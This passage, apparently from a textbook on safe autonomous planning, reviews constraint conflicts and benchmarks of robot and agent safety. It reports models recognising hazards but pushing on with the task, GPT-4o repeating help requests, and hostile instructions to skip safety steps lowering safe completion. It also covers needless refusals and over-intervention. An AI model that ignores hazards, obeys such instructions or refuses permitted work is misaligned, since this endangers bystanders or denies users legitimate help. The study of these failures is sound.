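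A designer can rank the constraints in advance and let the planner break the lower-ranked one by as little as possible. If the limit on loss comes first, the rover takes the detour and exceeds the interference limit by 10 units. If the relay point comes first, the rover slows down and runs twice the permitted risk.

Ranking the constraints is not always enough. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) distinguish contradictions between rules, which designers can often find before deployment, from conflicts that arise only in particular situations. They simulated several of these situational conflicts with an autonomous ship.

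In one simulation, a ship with urgent orders to return to port is 20 nautical miles from it when the ship learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. The sailor is 5 to 15 miles back, but the ship has only enough fuel to backtrack about 10 miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 variations with different weights on the rescue and the return. Some weights gave a good balance overall but sometimes made the ship head back to port after it had spotted the sailor, which violates a widely held duty to complete a rescue once the person is in sight.

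They found that a different policy performed almost as well. When fuel runs low, the ship turns back if it has not seen the sailor, but completes the rescue if it has. This resembles the lexicographic MDP described earlier, in which the order of the objectives depends on the state. The planner needs a state variable for whether the ship has seen the sailor, and a designer who thought only about fuel and distance might leave it out.

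In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the patrol ship can reach only one in time. All four constraints fall under the same duty, so ranking duties cannot decide between them. The best of three strategies was to help the ship with the highest ransom multiplied by the chance of arriving in time. Suppose the nearest ship faces a $1 million ransom and the patrol has a 90% chance of reaching it in time, the richest faces $5 million with a 20% chance, and a third faces $3 million with a 60% chance. The expected savings are $0.9 million, $1 million and $1.8 million, so the patrol should help the third ship.

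Ransom is a crude measure of severity because it doesn't account for danger to the crews. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of what people would expect of the ship instead of surveying anyone. The simulations help identify what information a planner needs, but they don't settle how it should weigh one duty against another.

### Recognising a hazard without acting on it

A planner may identify a hazard and carry on with the task anyway. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested this with language models that also process images. The models planned household tasks in simulated kitchens containing hazards such as a phone in a sink or an unattended stove. The benchmark uses a hazard-first rule:

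- If any hazard is present, take the action that corrects it, and continue until the hazard is gone.
- Otherwise, take the next action towards the goal.

A planner that gives safety strict priority without measuring severity treats the phone and the stove as equally urgent. This approach suits a kitchen where every hazard can be fixed quickly, but not a rover that is never completely safe.

In two separate tests on the same scenes, each model first judged whether a scene contained a hazard and then planned the next action as the robot. The results below are for scenes with written descriptions of the objects, which made the hazards easier to find.

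| Model | Hazards recognised | Hazards mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on only 100 examples because of its cost. It recognised 76.5% of the hazards that could make someone fall and corrected 11.8% of them. From images alone, it recognised 52.5% of all hazards and corrected 33.1%.

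The models could plan the ordinary parts of the task. When no hazard was present, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action 80.7% of the time. Most of the wrong actions chosen when a hazard was present were steps towards the goal, which suggests that the models prioritized the task over safety. Planning was also easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because the researchers supplied the correct action history at every step.

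Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then gave the planner warnings from a second copy of the same model that only looked for hazards. This raised the share of hazards that Qwen 3 VL 32B mitigated from 19.7% to 32.5%. For misused appliances, such as a microwave with metal inside, the share rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, but for fire hazards it fell from 71.2% to 43.7%. A separate safety judge is worth trying, but designers need to test it on each type of hazard, because the average can improve even when results for one type get much worse.

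*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines the next steps, from choosing a precaution to carrying it out. Its 23 tasks for a simulated robot arm include watering a plant beside a power strip and cutting fruit near a person's hand. The researchers tested GPT-4o and four other models that are now old.

In one version of the watering task, GPT-4o mini recognised the electrical hazard in all 100 runs. In 52 of them, its first plan included the right precaution, putting the power strip somewhere safe, but left out the necessary step of picking it up first. All 52 runs ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot still watered the plant.

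The researchers also added defence prompts, which are instructions that emphasise avoiding the risk, to four tasks. These prompts raised the share of runs that ended in a safe state for all three models tested. For GPT-4o, that share rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but safe completion fell from 0.59 to 0.21. For the much smaller Qwen 7B, safe completion rose from 0.19 to 0.47. Telling a model to be careful therefore does not have a predictable effect on the trade-off.

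Asking for help brought mixed results. In the fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o asked for help in 88 of 100 runs and finished 80 of those safely. But 80 of its 168 requests were repeats within the same run. The help available was for the hazard, but 20 of the 28 runs with repeated requests also had errors in planning the arm's motion. GPT-4o mini recognised the danger to the person in all 100 runs but never asked for help and ended every run unsafely.

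The planners in both benchmarks are language models, not MDP solvers, so these percentages do not predict how an MDP planner would behave. If an MDP's state includes a hazard and its costs include the harm, the hazard affects the Q-values. Accurate preconditions would also prevent the robot from putting down an object it had not picked up.

The lessons about how to test a system and what to include in its model carry over. Safe completion is a better measure than recognition or final safety alone, because a planner can score well on either without doing anything useful. The state should record whether help has already arrived and what problem remains. Otherwise, the planner may calculate the same benefit from asking again and repeat the request indefinitely. The percentages are more directly relevant to designers who use a language model to find hazards for an MDP planner, because a hazard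 that the language model misses never enters the state.

### Too much intervention

Nearly all the models in SafetyALFRED also reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. The effect of these false alarms depends on how rare real hazards are.

Suppose 1% of scenes contain a hazard, and a detector catches 90% of the hazards but also raises an alarm in half of the safe scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it catches 90 hazards and raises 4,950 false alarms. If the rover slows down after every alarm, and each slowdown causes 10 units of task interference, that amounts to 560 units of interference for each hazard caught.

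False alarms can also reduce safety, because interventions have risks of their own. A robot that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Negri's requirements are that at least 95% of interventions succeed and fewer than 2% create a new hazard. With the detector above, a system that just met both targets would remove about 86 hazards and create about 100.

A false alarm does not always change what the robot does. When Zhang and colleagues removed the flour from a candle-lighting task, GPT-4o still predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 runs, but it lit the candle every time and never asked for help. Counting only the false alarms would therefore have overstated how much they interfered with the task.

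A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive. The original design for Negri's warehouse robot has only two settings, normal operation and emergency stop, so mistaking an object for a person can halt the robot. The proposed supervisor has four levels of response, and the design also limits speed to 1.0 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. If the robot wrongly slows from 2.0 to 1.0 metre per second over a 4-metre stretch, it loses only two seconds.

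Caution can also stop a robot from acting at all. In the lunar trials with correct observations, 328 of 21,000 runs under the K-replanner rule ended because the planner ran out of permitted attempts. In nearly all of these, the rover was unsure whether it was holding something, or what it was holding. It needed an empty gripper to check whether a stand was free, but it could not empty the gripper until it knew that a stand was free. Huang and colleagues exhaustively searched 30 of these situations and found that 29 had no permitted way out.

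AKR avoided this trap because it let the rover try to put the object down on a stand it had not checked. No AKR run with correct observations ended this way. A planner that requires proof before every action may therefore be unable to gather that proof. Allowing actions on reasonable assumptions prevents this, as long as the actions really are reversible.

People may respond to needless interventions by switching the protection off or telling the robot to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the second case by giving the robot hostile instructions, such as to plug in a charger quickly without first moving a phone to safety. These instructions reduced safe completion by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 6 for Qwen 7B and 8 for Qwen 72B.

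A strict safety system can be less safe than a milder one if operators often turn it off. Suppose a strict system always makes the rover take the detour, but operators turn it off and continue at full speed on a fraction q of drives. Using the figures in the rover table, the probability of loss is then 0.002 + 0.018q. A milder system that only slows the rover down, and that nobody turns off, has a loss probability of 0.010. The strict system is safer until operators turn it off on about 44% of drives. Designers should therefore record how often people override a precaution and include those drives when estimating its benefit.

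*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure needless intervention. It tests language-model agents that use office software for tasks such as sharing files. Some scenarios have a *safe twin*, a nearly identical case in which the request is permitted. For example, an agent should refuse to send a confidential report to an outsider but agree to send it to an authorised colleague.

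Claude Opus 4.6 completed an unsafe action in 4% of the hostile cases and finished 74% of the safe twins. Llama-3.3-70B had an unsafe rate of 7% but finished 98% of the twins. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both measures, with an unsafe rate of 58% and only 62% of the twins finished, so an agent that intervenes needlessly is not always safer. The rates of needless refusal are harder to interpret, because Llama's 9% and its 98% completion rate add up to more than 100%, although each run is supposed to have only one outcome.

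BLINDSPOT also includes a template for finding the least restrictive intervention that prevents harm. It restores a recorded run to the moment before a critical decision, changes the agent's response and follows what happens next. The responses include a warning, a narrower version of the request, a request for approval and a complete block. Because everything before that moment stays the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the intervention.

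A rover team could replay simulated losses in the same way, first at a lower speed, then with a detour, then with a stop. If slowing down prevents a loss, a stop was unnecessary in that run. But the team would have to replay many losses before choosing a general rule. If precautions never cause a loss that continuing would have avoided, the rover table implies that slowing down prevents half of the losses, the detour 90% and stopping 95%. None of them prevents every loss, so the designer still has to decide how much interference the remaining losses justify.
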